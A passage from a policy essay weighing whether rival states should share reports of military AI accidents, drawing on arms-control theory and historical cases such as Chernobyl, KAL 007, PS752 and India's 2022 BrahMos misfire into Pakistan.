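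The *Gettysburg* investigation contains many such details. Air Force Times, citing it, reports that Link 16, the data network connecting American ships and jets, was down from about six in the evening until just after nine on the night of the shootdown. The equipment that distinguishes friends from foes had been failing for weeks, and the strike group had mostly not repaired it. The cruiser and the carrier had been apart for nearly 60 per cent of their time under way. The Navy's code word for possible friendly fire, "Bittersweet", is also now public. A planner could infer from these details that such a group is most likely to mistake its own jets for missiles when the jets are returning in the hours after a network failure.

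A's censors don't know what B has already collected, so judging what a report would reveal is harder than they may realise. It would help if one office kept every report A has sent and judged each new one by what it adds to the earlier ones, though the office would still have to guess what B has collected from other sources.

### The trade-off in arms control

Arms control has a closely related problem. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states often refuse inspections because inspectors who can find hidden weapons also see other things, such as how to attack the base they are visiting. This helps explain why states spend so much on weapons when agreed limits would leave both sides better off. Fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation, is incomplete because with enough inspectors neither side could cheat for long.

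Their model has two states. One could arm in secret, while the other watches and could respond by arming itself or going to war. The watched state decides whether to allow monitoring, which makes its cheating easier to catch but may also make it easier to defeat. A deal therefore has to allow enough monitoring to detect cheating without leaving the watched state too vulnerable to attack.

The first is transparency. The watched state will not cheat in secret if

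δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds within one period, k is the cost of the attempt, and G is how much better off the cheat would be with the new weapons than under punishment. S is the total value a deal creates for the two states, which the cheat's share can come from. τ is the chance that monitoring detects an attempt, and δ, which is below one, discounts the next period. The left side is the cheat's expected loss, either because the arming succeeds and becomes obvious or because it fails and the other side notices. The right side is the temptation to cheat. Better monitoring raises the left side, so there is a lowest τ that will deter cheating.

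The second requirement is that monitoring leave the watched state secure. The more the watching state learns, the better it would do in a war, and beyond some level of monitoring it would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. Suppose a deal needs at least a 40 per cent chance of detecting cheating. The two states can agree if the watched state can safely allow 60 per cent, but not if it can safely allow only 30 per cent, even though both would gain from a deal. Coe and Vaynman also prove that if monitoring revealed nothing of military use, some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

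Safety reports have a minimum and a maximum too. The minimum is the detail B's engineers need to recreate the failure in their own software. The maximum is the most detail A can give before it would lose more from B exploiting the report than it gains from B's boats being safer. The analogy is loose, because B isn't checking whether A has kept a promise, and A chooses every word of the report instead of admitting inspectors. But the trade-off is severe under the same condition. Coe and Vaynman write that it is worst when other secrets are "colocated" with what the inspectors need to see. In the reef case, the ten seconds and the rain are both what B needs to know and what A wants to keep secret. The trade-off was milder in the American near miss with the Chinese ship, because the lesson about labelling AI-generated claims didn't depend on any secret intelligence.

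Between the world wars, the great powers managed to limit battleships because the limits didn't need inspectors. Battleships took years to build, typically in the open, so spies and newspapers could count them. Limits on air forces would have needed inspectors, because a factory could switch from airliners to bombers, and talks on those limits failed.

The shooting at the reef resembles the battleship case, because B saw what the boat did. Horowitz and Scharre point out that outsiders can observe how an autonomous craft behaves even if they can't inspect its code. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre apply Coe and Vaynman's argument to military AI and list rules about visible features, such as a craft's size or behaviour, among the alternatives to intrusive inspections. A misfire on A's own test range is more like the aircraft factory case, because B can learn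 about it only if A discloses it.

Negotiators can sometimes ease the trade-off by asking for less information. In the early 1980s the United States proposed letting inspectors visit missile-related sites anywhere at any time. It later decided it couldn't accept its own proposal, partly because Soviet inspectors might see American stealth and radar technology. In 1987 the two sides agreed to more limited inspections. At one missile factory, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

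Something similar might work for software. A could send B a list of fifty test scenes, including the three that its own software failed, without saying which three. B would run all fifty and find out where its own classifier is weak, but could only guess where A's is. Testing would take B a few days. This method would not help with the ten-second delay, which is a decision about people rather than an image that software can misclassify.

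Withholding information can make a rival suspect something worse. Before 2003 Iraq obstructed inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the office in charge of his security, and senior American officials took this as evidence that he was hiding weapons, though he no longer had any. Coe and Vaynman conclude that he was protecting himself, since the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and was reportedly using their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. If A left the entry on autonomy blank to protect its rules of engagement, B might likewise conclude that somebody had ordered the shot.

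### When would sharing pay?

A could weigh a report with a rough test. The numbers below are invented and only illustrate how the parts fit together. Sharing pays if

(chance that B has the flaw) × (yearly chance that it causes an incident) × (share of that risk the report removes) × (cost of the incident to A)

exceeds

(chance that B exploits the report) × (damage to A).

Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that B's software has the same flaw, and that the flaw, if present, has a 2 per cent chance each year of causing an incident that does A 1,000 units of damage. The report would halve that risk, but there is a 10 per cent chance that B would use the report to do 50 units of damage.

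| | Benefit to A | Expected damage to A | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full report before the repair | 0.3 × 0.02 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 3 | 0.1 × 50 = 5 | Withhold |
| Full report after the repair | 0.3 × 0.02 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 3 | 0.02 × 50 = 1 | Share |
| Vague report before the repair | 0.3 × 0.02 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 0.6 | 0.02 × 50 = 1 | Withhold |

With these numbers, A should share the full report whenever the chance of exploitation is below 6 per cent. Repairing the flaw brings the chance below that level because it makes the flaw useless to an attacker, and B can still learn the same lesson from the report. In the last row, A instead makes the report so vague that B can hardly exploit it or learn from it. The result also depends heavily on how similar the two sides' software is. If the chance that B shares the flaw is 10 per cent rather than 30, the benefit of a full report falls to 1, which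 roughly equals the expected harm even after the repair.

The test compares one year of benefit with damage that is counted once. If B would otherwise have kept the flaw for five years, the benefit is about 15, and A should share even before the repair. But the test also treats each report separately, and the fourth report in a series can do far more damage than the first. It also counts only harm to A, so injuries to B's sailors matter only as far as they cause trouble for A, and a fishing crew from a third country may not count at all.

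It also leaves out the further gain to A if B sends a report in return. Lamberth and Scharre regard reciprocity as the main reason states keep to limits on weapons. They cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, which found that states rarely held back when their opponents did not. That evidence is about restraint in war, but A also seems likely to stop sending reports after a year or two without a reply.

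The worst problem with the test is that nobody knows the numbers. An intelligence officer can imagine exactly how B would exploit the ten-second delay, and would be blamed if it did. If a report helps B's engineers prevent a shooting by B's boats, nobody gets credit. Officials will therefore tend to overestimate the harm from sharing, on the right side of the test. A government that wants to share anything may have to ask someone other than its intelligence service to estimate the benefit, on the left.

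### Would the report improve B's weapons?

The test also assumes that A wants B's boats to work better. According to *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from the American think tank RAND, sharing "seatbelts and brakes" could help China "drive faster and more dangerously". The commentary draws a comparison with permissive action links, locks that prevent unauthorised people from setting off a nuclear weapon. The United States shared the basic idea with the Soviet Union in the 1960s but later refused to share the technology with Pakistan. American officials feared that Pakistan would keep its weapons at higher readiness if it had better locks, raising the overall risk.

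The same could happen at the reef. If B trusts its boats more, it may send more of them and let them go closer. If B uses the report to halve their error rate but then triples its patrols, A's sailors would face 50 percent more accidents than before.

RAND accepts that there is some truth in the argument that Chinese researchers would discover most of the same techniques anyway, but answers that a lead of even a few months could be valuable. That is a fair point about methods for building the most advanced AI. It is less convincing about a classifier that misreads ships' hulls in the rain, where a few months' lead would rarely be decisive.

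A better reply is that A can share only the part of a lesson that prevents accidents without helping B fight. Advice on retraining a classifier would also improve B's aim, so A can withhold it. But if A only recommends that an operator confirm every shot in heavy rain, B's boats will shoot fewer people by accident and, if anything, fight more slowly. Locks on nuclear weapons similarly made a bomb harder to misuse without making it more powerful. The Pakistani case shows that sharing even this kind of measure isn't entirely safe.

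*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) warns that cooperating on safety could advance dangerous AI everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose other secrets, or give the rival an opening for sabotage. The paper considers verification research and shared protocols, including standards for AI incidents such as a common definition, less risky than shared infrastructure or joint testing of models. RAND likewise recommends incident reporting as a safer subject for American and Chinese experts than technical cooperation. It also says the United States could learn from China, where all three existing AI regulations required some form of incident reporting by early 2025.

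These findings are encouraging, but they apply only to a blank report form. Two rivals can agree on what to call a near miss without revealing anything. Bucknall and colleagues say this is safe because a protocol records what everybody already knows, and they suggest avoiding detailed practices that touch on national security. The completed report about the boat consists almost entirely of such details. Bucknall and colleagues also note that a reporting protocol would have to settle which details to share, with whom and after how serious an incident, but they leave those choices open.

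### Would admitting a weakness invite attack?

Britain's government worried about this in the early 1930s, while deciding whether to accept foreign inspectors as part of a disarmament deal. The Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material were dangerously low, which was tolerable only as long as other countries didn't know, and the minister in charge of the navy spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". The government feared losing France's trust more than an immediate attack, because France was relying on a British promise to help defend it. Coe and Vaynman use the episode to explain why Britain resisted inspections. A might have similar worries if its allies were counting on the same boats to protect them.

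A supply shortage weakens a whole navy, whereas the flaw at the reef affects only one kind of boat in one kind of weather. A navy that depended entirely on those boats would have good reason to delay its report until it had fixed them, but most navies could send crewed ships instead for a few weeks.

Armed forces also tend to exaggerate how much their secrets matter. Soviet commanders long resisted inspections of missile sites. In the mid-1980s the political leadership decided that the commanders were mostly hiding bureaucratic excess and incompetence, and that inspections would embarrass them without affecting the balance of power. Coe and Vaynman think this change of mind helped make the 1987 missile treaty possible. When A's navy objects to a report, A's leaders might ask whether B could exploit it or whether it would only embarrass the navy.

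The US Navy evidently thought it could tolerate the embarrassment of publishing the *Gettysburg* report, although it removed parts of the text first.

### Sending less, or sending it later

If the full report is too dangerous, A has several ways to send part of it.

| Form | What B can still learn | What A still gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Type of failure only | Roughly what to test for | That the system has failed in this way |
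| Full report after the repair | Nearly everything, but late | How the force operates, and how fast it repairs software |
| Statistics | How wary to be of A's boats | How reliable they are, and perhaps how much they patrol |
| Test failures | Technical faults | Which systems are on the way |

A report that gives only the type of failure is safe, but it can easily be useless. The Navy's summary of the *Gettysburg* investigation, reprinted by SeaWaves, attributes the incident to too little integrated training, a lack of "forceful backup" (sailors speaking up when they think a superior is making a mistake) on the cruiser, and poor cohesion across the strike group. These findings may be true, but they could apply to almost any accident at sea. For the boat at the reef, "misidentified a vessel" would be just as uninformative. Adding "approaching bow first in poor visibility" would let B's engineers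 start testing the same afternoon, but it would also show B's planners where to look for a weakness, so A would want to fix the fault first.

Waiting for the repair often looks like the best of the four options, although B's boats keep the flaw in the meantime. If the repair took six months, A would lose half of the first year's benefit in the test above. It would then gain 1.5 that year with an expected loss of 1, which is still better than gaining 3 with an expected loss of 5 by sending the report at once. Before sending the report, A must be sure that every boat has the new software, including any it has sold abroad. Waiting doesn't help with the staffing and the rules of engagement unless A changes those as well, and if the fault is in the camera, a repair may take years.

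What a government removes from a report matters as much as when it publishes. In the published *Gettysburg* investigation, the Navy blacked out many of the conclusions, and Air Force Times concludes that it remains somewhat uncertain how the Navy will prevent similar accidents. The admiral who oversaw the investigation recommended sending it to dozens of units within the Navy so that they could change their practices. Outsiders can therefore read in detail how the ship's defences failed, but much less about the remedy. The Navy presumably had reasons for this, some of them disciplinary. In a report to a rival, it would be better to describe the remedy fully and give less detail about the failure, because B needs the remedy for its own boats and can do little harm with it.

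Statistics help B decide how much distance to keep, but they don't help its engineers fix anything. They can also reveal more than A intended. If A reports eight wrong identifications in a year and elsewhere gives a rate of four per thousand hours at sea, B can work out that A's boats spent 2,000 hours at sea that year. A should give the rate or the count, but not both.

A report on a test failure would leave out most operational secrets, because a trial off A's own coast involves no patrol routes or rules of engagement. Some test failures are already public. *US Navy's Autonomous Drone Fleet Faces AI Failures and Accidents During Testing* (2025), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, covers the American drone-boat accidents and names both manufacturers. An official report on the collision could add the cause and the repair without revealing much else about the boats. But test reports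 would usually tell B about weapons it hasn't encountered yet, and A may mind that more than disclosing the failure. Trials are also a poor guide to encounters, because the operators expect trouble and no foreign captain is acting unpredictably nearby.

Horowitz and Scharre propose sharing even less. A could describe how it tests its boats without disclosing the results, just as the United States encourages other countries to review the legality of new weapons but does not share its own reviews. If A told B that it now tests every classifier in heavy rain against vessels seen from the front, B would have most of the useful advice, but it might also wonder whether an incident had prompted the tests.

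## Do states tell rivals about their own accidents, and are they believed?

Since 1971, rival states have promised to tell each other about certain accidents, mostly nuclear ones. But governments have usually kept quiet until someone else found out, and rivals have then doubted their explanations. The fullest recent example is a cruise missile that India launched into Pakistan by mistake in March 2022. The missile was unarmed and hurt nobody. India had hotlines to Pakistan but didn't use them.

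### What states have promised

The United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on accidental nuclear war in September 1971. Each side must immediately tell the other about an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and could start a nuclear war. Each must also report unidentified objects detected by its missile-warning systems, or interference with those systems, if either could lead to war. Urgent messages go over the hotline. The agreement does not specify what a message must contain.

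A near miss eight years later showed how much the wording left out. On 9 November 1979, data from a training exercise got into the live computers of the American warning centre, which displayed a large Soviet missile attack for several minutes. American officers worked out that the alarm was false. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, learned about it from the press and complained privately to President Jimmy Carter, whose government rejected the complaint. The Americans could argue that they did not have to notify Moscow because there were no real missiles.

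Governments adopted a more detailed treaty, the *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986), in September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster. A state must give notice when an accident releases, or will probably release, radioactive material that may cross a border and affect safety in another state. It must "forthwith" tell the affected states and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) what happened, when and, where appropriate, exactly where. It must then promptly send what it knows about the facility, the cause, the release, the weather and any protective measures, and update this information as the emergency develops.

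The convention calls for an alert first and the beginnings of a safety report soon afterwards. The sender may give an "assumed or established" cause, so it can include a guess if it labels it as one. It can also send details in confidence. Both provisions would suit AI incidents, where for weeks the sender may know only that its software did something odd.

The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident does not include nuclear weapons in its list of facilities and activities. The list does include "any nuclear reactor wherever located", which would cover the reactor of a military submarine. For accidents involving anything else, states "may" give notice, and the five recognised nuclear powers declared that they would report weapon accidents voluntarily. Even the binding part of the convention has not always produced a report. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across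 Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal, and no government admitted responsibility. Scientists later traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia reprocesses nuclear fuel, but Russia denied any accident there. The amounts were too small to endanger people in Europe, so a government could have claimed that it had no duty to notify.

The Vienna Document, a set of political commitments among the 57 states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, comes closest to covering military accidents in general. Under paragraph 17, a state whose forces are involved in "hazardous incidents of a military nature" should quickly tell the others what it knows, and any affected state may ask for clarification. According to NATO (2016), no state had ever used the paragraph, and the participating states had never agreed on a form for the notice.

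Governments used the Vienna Document to ask about other states' conduct but never to volunteer information about their own, even though the European Leadership Network recorded more than 60 close military encounters between March 2014 and August 2015. In 2014, states made 21 requests under paragraph 16, which lets them question another state's unusual military activities. Poland and several other states proposed deadlines for reporting incidents and a meeting at which the forces involved would explain themselves, but the members did not adopt a new version of the document in 2016, when one was due. In *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, Miotto still considers the document a good model for confidence-building on military AI.

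In February 2007, India and Pakistan agreed to notify each other immediately of any nuclear weapon accident that could spread fallout across their border or start a nuclear war. The *Agreement on Reducing the Risk from Accidents Relating to Nuclear Weapons*, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, names two hotlines for this, one between the countries' top diplomats and one between their directors general of military operations, the generals in charge of day-to-day operations. Neither country may share the information with a third without the other's consent, except where the environment, public health or safety is concerned. Each must also act in ways the other is less likely to misread.

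| Agreement | What triggers notice | What the notice must contain | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet, 1971 | A possible unintended nuclear detonation, or unexplained signals in warning systems, with a risk of nuclear war | Not specified | No clear public case |
| Early notification convention, 1986 | A radioactive release that may cross a border; weapon accidents are optional | Time, nature, place where appropriate; then cause, release, weather and measures taken | Nobody reported the 2017 ruthenium release |
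| Vienna Document, paragraph 17 | A hazardous military incident | Whatever information is available | None by 2016 |
| India–Pakistan, 2007 | A nuclear weapon accident with cross-border fallout or a risk of nuclear war | "Relevant information" | No clear public case |

### Three late admissions

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl exploded early on 26 April 1986. On the morning of 28 April, radiation alarms went off at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear power station more than a thousand kilometres away. Swedish officials first looked for a leak of their own, then asked Moscow, which initially denied knowing of any accident. That evening Soviet television broadcast a few sentences confirming the accident. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, didn't speak about it publicly until 14 May.

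In August 1986 a Soviet delegation gave foreign experts in Vienna a long account of the Chernobyl disaster, and its frankness surprised them. But the delegation put most of the blame on the operators and much less on the reactor's design. The Soviet Union was still running other reactors of that type. In 1992, after more information had come out, an IAEA advisory group shifted much of the blame to the design. A safety report can therefore sound candid and include plenty of correct detail, but still be wrong about the part its author most needs to protect.

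The Soviet government reacted faster to its next nuclear emergency. On 3 October 1986 an explosion crippled the Soviet missile submarine K-219 in the Atlantic. Gorbachev told President Ronald Reagan about it the next day and assured him there was no danger of a nuclear explosion. This may be the best example of one superpower alerting the other to a nuclear weapon accident. Chernobyl had made secrecy look foolish, the two men were about to meet in Iceland, and the submarine was on the surface, where American aircraft could photograph it.

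On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007, which had strayed over Soviet territory, and killed all 269 people aboard. The Soviet government first said that an unidentified aircraft had entered its airspace and flown on towards the Sea of Japan. On 6 September the United States played recordings of the fighter pilot's radio transmissions to the UN Security Council, and the same day the Soviet government admitted that its fighter had stopped the flight. It insisted that the airliner had been spying. Soviet divers found the flight recorders that autumn, but the recorders remained hidden until after the Soviet Union collapsed.

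After investigators obtained the recorders, they concluded in 1993 that Soviet commanders had assumed the airliner was an American reconnaissance plane. Saying in 1983 that it had misidentified the plane would have been Moscow's least damaging option. The Reagan administration accused the Soviets of knowingly killing civilians, a claim American intelligence analysts soon doubted. So both governments were publicly committed to blaming a deliberate act, although the most likely explanation was an error.

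Iran took three days to admit a similar error. On 8 January 2020, hours after firing missiles at American forces in Iraq, its Revolutionary Guards shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752 near Tehran, killing 176 people. Iranian officials denied that a missile had hit the plane, but Canada's prime minister said on 9 January that intelligence indicated one had. A video of the strike also appeared. On 11 January Iran admitted to "human error". A Guards commander said the operator had mistaken the airliner for a cruise missile, couldn't reach his superiors, and had ten seconds to decide.

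Iran's final report, in March 2021, added that the crew had failed to realign their air-defence unit after moving it, so it showed aircraft coming from the wrong direction. Canada's review found no evidence that Iran had shot the plane down on purpose, but criticised the Iranian account for not explaining why so many safeguards had failed and why the airspace was open. The victims' governments accepted that there had been a mistake but did not trust the people who explained it, which is probably as close to acceptance as a state can expect after three days of denial.

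### The missile at Mian Channu

India's accident began at about seven in the evening, Indian time, on 9 March 2022. The Federation of American Scientists' *Flying Under The Radar* reconstructs the flight from official statements and open sources. Pakistan's air force first detected an object at 18:43:43 Pakistani time, 104 kilometres inside India, flying south-west at more than twice the speed of sound. After 70 to 80 kilometres it turned north-west, and it crossed the border at 18:46:45. It came down near the town of Mian Channu at 18:50:29, having flown 124 kilometres over Pakistan in less than four minutes.

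The object was almost certainly a BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile that India developed with Russia. It damaged some property. Several airliners had been flying close to its path, and India had not warned pilots because it had not planned a launch. The missile apparently had no self-destruct mechanism, so nobody could stop it after launch.

An alert in the hour after the flight would have helped Pakistan's commanders decide how to respond, though none could have reached them in time to affect the flight. Pakistan's air defence centre grounded military and civilian aircraft for nearly six hours, and it reportedly kept frontline bases and strike aircraft on high alert until the afternoon of 14 March. Bloomberg News' *Errant Indian Missile Nearly Led to Pakistan Retaliatory Strike* (2022), citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that Pakistan prepared to fire a similar missile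 back but held off because an initial assessment suggested something was wrong.

India meanwhile shut down its missile systems to prevent another launch, according to the same sources, but did not call Pakistan. The hotline between the two countries' directors general of military operations was working. The Stimson Center's *Political Incentives Will Determine the Next India-Pakistan Missile Agreement* (2024) recounts that the directors had renewed a ceasefire over it in February 2021 and agreed then to use it to "resolve any unforeseen situation or misunderstanding". Pakistan doesn't seem to have used it that night either.

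India may not have known straight away where its missile had gone. Defence Minister Rajnath Singh told parliament, according to NDTV, that "it was later learnt" that it had landed in Pakistan. That might excuse a delay of an hour or two, but it can't explain why India stayed silent after Pakistan's military held a press conference about the missile on 10 March.

The 2007 agreement was little help because it covered accidents "relating to nuclear weapons", and India treats the BrahMos as a conventional missile. It may also have expired by the time of the accident in March 2022, since *India responds positively to Pakistan's proposal for extension in the bilateral Agreement* (2017), from Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, announced an extension to that year. A separate agreement requires the two countries to announce ballistic missile tests but leaves out cruise missiles such as the BrahMos,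 so neither agreement covered the accident. An AI incident channel would have the same problem if its definitions depended on what kind of weapon had failed, because the state in the missile's path doesn't yet know what kind it is.

### What India said, and what Pakistan asked

India made its first public statement on 11 March, in 75 words by The Wire's count. *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan* (Kimball, 2022) quotes its central claim, that during routine maintenance "a technical malfunction led to the accidental firing of a missile". The defence ministry expressed regret and ordered an inquiry. Singh repeated most of this in parliament four days later, but still didn't name the missile, the launch site or the service that had fired it.

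Pakistan's foreign ministry called India's explanation "simplistic". On 12 March it published a list of questions, which Dawn's *Why did India fail to immediately inform about accidental missile launch* reproduces. The ministry asked what had happened, what safeguards India had, what type of missile it was, how it had ended up in Pakistan and why it had not destroyed itself. It also asked whether India kept missiles ready to launch during maintenance, why India had taken so long to say anything, and whether the armed forces or "some rogue elements" had been handling the missile. It demanded a joint investigation because the missile had landed in Pakistan.

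A safety report would answer most of these questions, but India had fair reasons to withhold some of the answers. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Indian defence sources suggested that the missile followed its wartime route, without a final target. If so, an honest account of the flight path would have revealed to Pakistan how India planned to attack it. Pakistani officers on a joint inquiry would also have learned how India's launch crews work. India refused that inquiry and offered nothing in its place, though it could have said whether the missile had a self-destruct mechanism, or what it had changed to prevent another accidental launch during maintenance.

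Indian officials also changed their explanation within weeks, from a malfunction to human error. Later evidence supports the new explanation, but the Federation of American Scientists points out that India also had a commercial reason to prefer it. Six weeks before the accident, India had agreed to sell the BrahMos missile to the Philippines for about $375 million, its largest arms export, and a buyer worries less about crew error than about a missile that can launch through a malfunction. The Soviet account of Chernobyl had similarly blamed the operators rather than the reactor.

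India dismissed three air force officers in August 2022. The day after India announced the dismissals, Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said in *Pakistan rejects India's purported closure of the incident* (2022) that individual human error could not cover up "systemic loopholes", and repeated its demand for a joint inquiry.

The actual cause came out when one of the three officers, Wing Commander Abhinav Sharma, challenged his dismissal in the Delhi High Court. In March 2023 the government's lawyer told the judges that the launch had embarrassed India and "could have led to a situation of war", according to The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation*. Scroll's *Accidental firing of missile into Pakistan caused loss of Rs 24 crore* reports that the government said it decided against a court martial partly because the international community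 wanted to know the "practical details" of the firing.

A year later the air force gave the court some of those details anyway. Editorji's *IAF reveals what led to accidental BrahMos missile firing towards Pakistan* reports its finding that the missile's combat connectors had remained plugged into a junction box. They should have been unplugged before the launcher moved by road for an inspection. Kazmi, writing for a Pakistani think tank, cites Sharma's claim that two other officers had overridden safety messages and ignored a bright red warning about firing a live weapon. Pakistan therefore waited two years to learn the cause, which emerged through lawyers' arguments over who was to blame.

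### Was India believed?

Pakistani officials responded differently in public. Moeed Yusuf, the national security adviser, asked whether the launch was inadvertent "or something more intentional" and said it was hard to believe anything the Indian government said. Before India admitted anything, the military's spokesman had said the missile was "certainly unarmed" and left India to explain its intentions. Pakistan did not fire back, and it acted as if it thought the launch was probably an accident but saw no reason to spare India criticism.

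India's statements can't have contributed much to that judgement, because Pakistan made it during the two days when India said nothing. The missile itself was better evidence, since a deliberate attack would hardly have consisted of one unarmed missile aimed at nothing in particular. The Stimson Center adds that the ceasefire was holding and that both armies were busy on other borders, Pakistan's with Afghanistan and India's with China. If the same radar track had appeared during a crisis, Pakistan would have been much less patient.

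India and Pakistan did not extend their missile test agreement to cruise missiles after the BrahMos accident. According to the Stimson Center, India would have seen a new agreement as conceding that Pakistan's criticism was right. Putting the BrahMos under rules like those for ballistic missiles would also have weakened India's claim that the missile is not a nuclear weapon. So even when an accident makes a reporting agreement more useful, it can make signing more awkward for the state that had the accident.

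In May 2025 India deliberately fired cruise missiles, including the BrahMos, at Pakistan for the first time, according to the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025). If another missile crosses the border unannounced, Pakistan will have much less reason to assume the launch was a mistake.

The same four-day conflict produced an accident claim about a loitering munition, a weapon much closer to military AI. These drones circle over an area until they find a target, then dive into it. In August 2026 General Anil Chauhan, India's former chief of defence staff, said that one had been searching for radars near Sargodha when it ran out of flying time, and that it may have hit Pakistan's Kirana Hills, a site associated with its nuclear programme. It was probably an Israeli-designed Harop, according to NDTV's *Low On Fuel, Indian Drone Inadvertently Hit Pak's Kirana Hills Nuke Facility* (2026).

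This account came from a retired officer fifteen months after the event. Until then, India had distanced itself from the site and Pakistan had stayed quiet, according to Daily Pakistan's *India denied knowing about Pakistan's Nuclear Facility at Kirana Hills* (2026). Perhaps Pakistan didn't want to draw attention to the place. Even some Indians question how accidental the hit was. In IANS's *Experts react to ex-CDS Chauhan's remarks on Kirana Hills incident* (2026), the retired Major General Dhruv Katoch accepts that the remarks show no intent to strike the hills, but says the munition struck them "very, very accurately". He also links the strike to Washington's sudden interest in stopping the fighting, so an accident could have benefited India.

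### Why governments wait

The delays before each government admitted what had happened are fairly similar, and outsiders had always learned something first, or could easily do so.

| Case | Time to first admission | What outsiders already had |
|---|---|---|
| KAL 007, 1983 | Five days | Recordings of the Soviet pilot |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Nearly three days | Radiation readings in Sweden |
| Submarine K-219, 1986 | One day | A damaged submarine on the surface |
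| PS752, 2020 | Three days | Intelligence reports and a video |
| BrahMos, 2022 | Two days | Pakistan's radar track and the wreckage |

The table can't include accidents that outsiders never noticed, so it makes governments look more forthcoming than they are. In the cases it does include, governments seem to have admitted accidents because discovery was likely. Admitting an accident harms a government about as much whether or not it has been caught, but continued denial does more harm once the other side has the wreckage.

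Blame and money can also discourage states from admitting accidents. Iran offered 150,000 dollars for each person killed on PS752, and several governments have taken Iran to the International Court of Justice. An admission may ruin the officials who would have to draft it. Embarrassment seems to matter even when nobody is hurt, as India's lawyer told the court in Delhi. A government may reasonably worry that an apology in the first hour, before it knows the facts, will turn out to be false and be used against it later.

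These cases show little sign that fear of retaliation made states speak quickly, though it should be their strongest reason to do so. India risked a retaliatory missile and still waited two days, perhaps because nobody in Delhi knew what Pakistan was preparing. If State A's uncrewed boat shoots at State B's sailors near the disputed reef, A should expect the same problem, because its officers will feel the embarrassment at once but may not see B preparing to retaliate.

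In a near miss that B never noticed, A risks neither retaliation nor discovery, and only the embarrassment is left.

### When is an accident claim credible?

Any government can blame a malfunction for something it did on purpose. In May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane. To hide the deliberate flight, the United States invented an accident. NASA announced that a weather research aircraft had gone missing after its pilot reported trouble with his oxygen. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev then revealed that the Soviets had captured the pilot alive and recovered most of the aircraft.

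Uncrewed boats would make the same lie easier for A. If A wants to find out how B's patrols respond when a boat comes within 200 metres, it can send one in, watch, and blame the navigation software. B would have no pilot to capture and question. Kahn (2022), in *Mending the "Broken Arrow"*, adds that telling a deliberate act from a failure is especially hard when the state using an automated system understands it poorly.

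Claims can also be partly true, which makes them harder to judge. Beijing said the Chinese balloon of 2023 was a civilian weather craft that had been blown off course. American officials were sure it was built for surveillance, but some came to think the wind really had pushed it off its intended route. Beijing's lie about the balloon's purpose made its claim about the wind hard to believe.

A little arithmetic shows why the words alone carry so little information. Suppose B thinks an accident and a deliberate probe equally likely. A would claim a malfunction in either case, so after hearing the claim B should still put the chance of an accident at 50 per cent. Now suppose A also recalls all its boats to harbour, and B reckons that A would do this after 80 per cent of real accidents but only 20 per cent of probes, because a recall would spoil the probe. Seeing the boats leave, B should raise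 the chance of an accident to

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

or 80 per cent. The numbers are invented, but the principle holds for any evidence. It should change B's mind only as far as an honest sender is more likely to produce it than a dishonest one.

A visible stand-down is a fairly credible signal because the sender has to give something up and the rival can see it. India stood down its missile systems one evening in 2022, which left it briefly weaker. This would probably have reassured Pakistan more than anything else done that evening, but Pakistan couldn't see it and India didn't mention it.

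Speed helps for a similar reason. A message that arrives before the rival has complained can't be an excuse made up after getting caught. But a fast message with wrong details may do lasting harm. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. The Pentagon admitted this the same day, but also said that the airliner had been descending towards the ship outside its normal corridor. The Navy's inquiry found that the airliner had been climbing, inside the corridor, and the Americans didn't acknowledge until 1992 that the cruiser had been in Iranian waters. Iran has never accepted that it was an accident. The Americans would have done better to admit the shot that day and say that they didn't yet know the rest.

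Details are persuasive when the rival can check them. B can compare the boat's reported position with its own radar, so a wrong position would expose A, but B can't check a statement that the classifier confused two kinds of hull. B could rely on a log only if it had reason to think A had not edited it, and A can edit its own software records more easily than it can fake a missile's wreckage.

Punishing those responsible is also a sacrifice for a government, though India's dismissals came five months late and did not impress Pakistan. A record of honesty takes years to build, so a government can't create one during a crisis. Yusuf's remark about the Indian government shows the effect of a bad reputation, because he was disputing a claim that turned out to be broadly true.

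### Do accidents and lost drones provoke less retaliation?

Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, ran wargames with American military officers and other security professionals and published the results in 2022 as *Wargame of Drones*. Teams faced the same crisis, except that the enemy shot down a crewed aircraft in one version and a drone in the other. The teams that lost a drone retaliated less severely. The games also suggested that players were more willing to send drones on risky missions, so using drones may lead to more incidents but make each one less dangerous.

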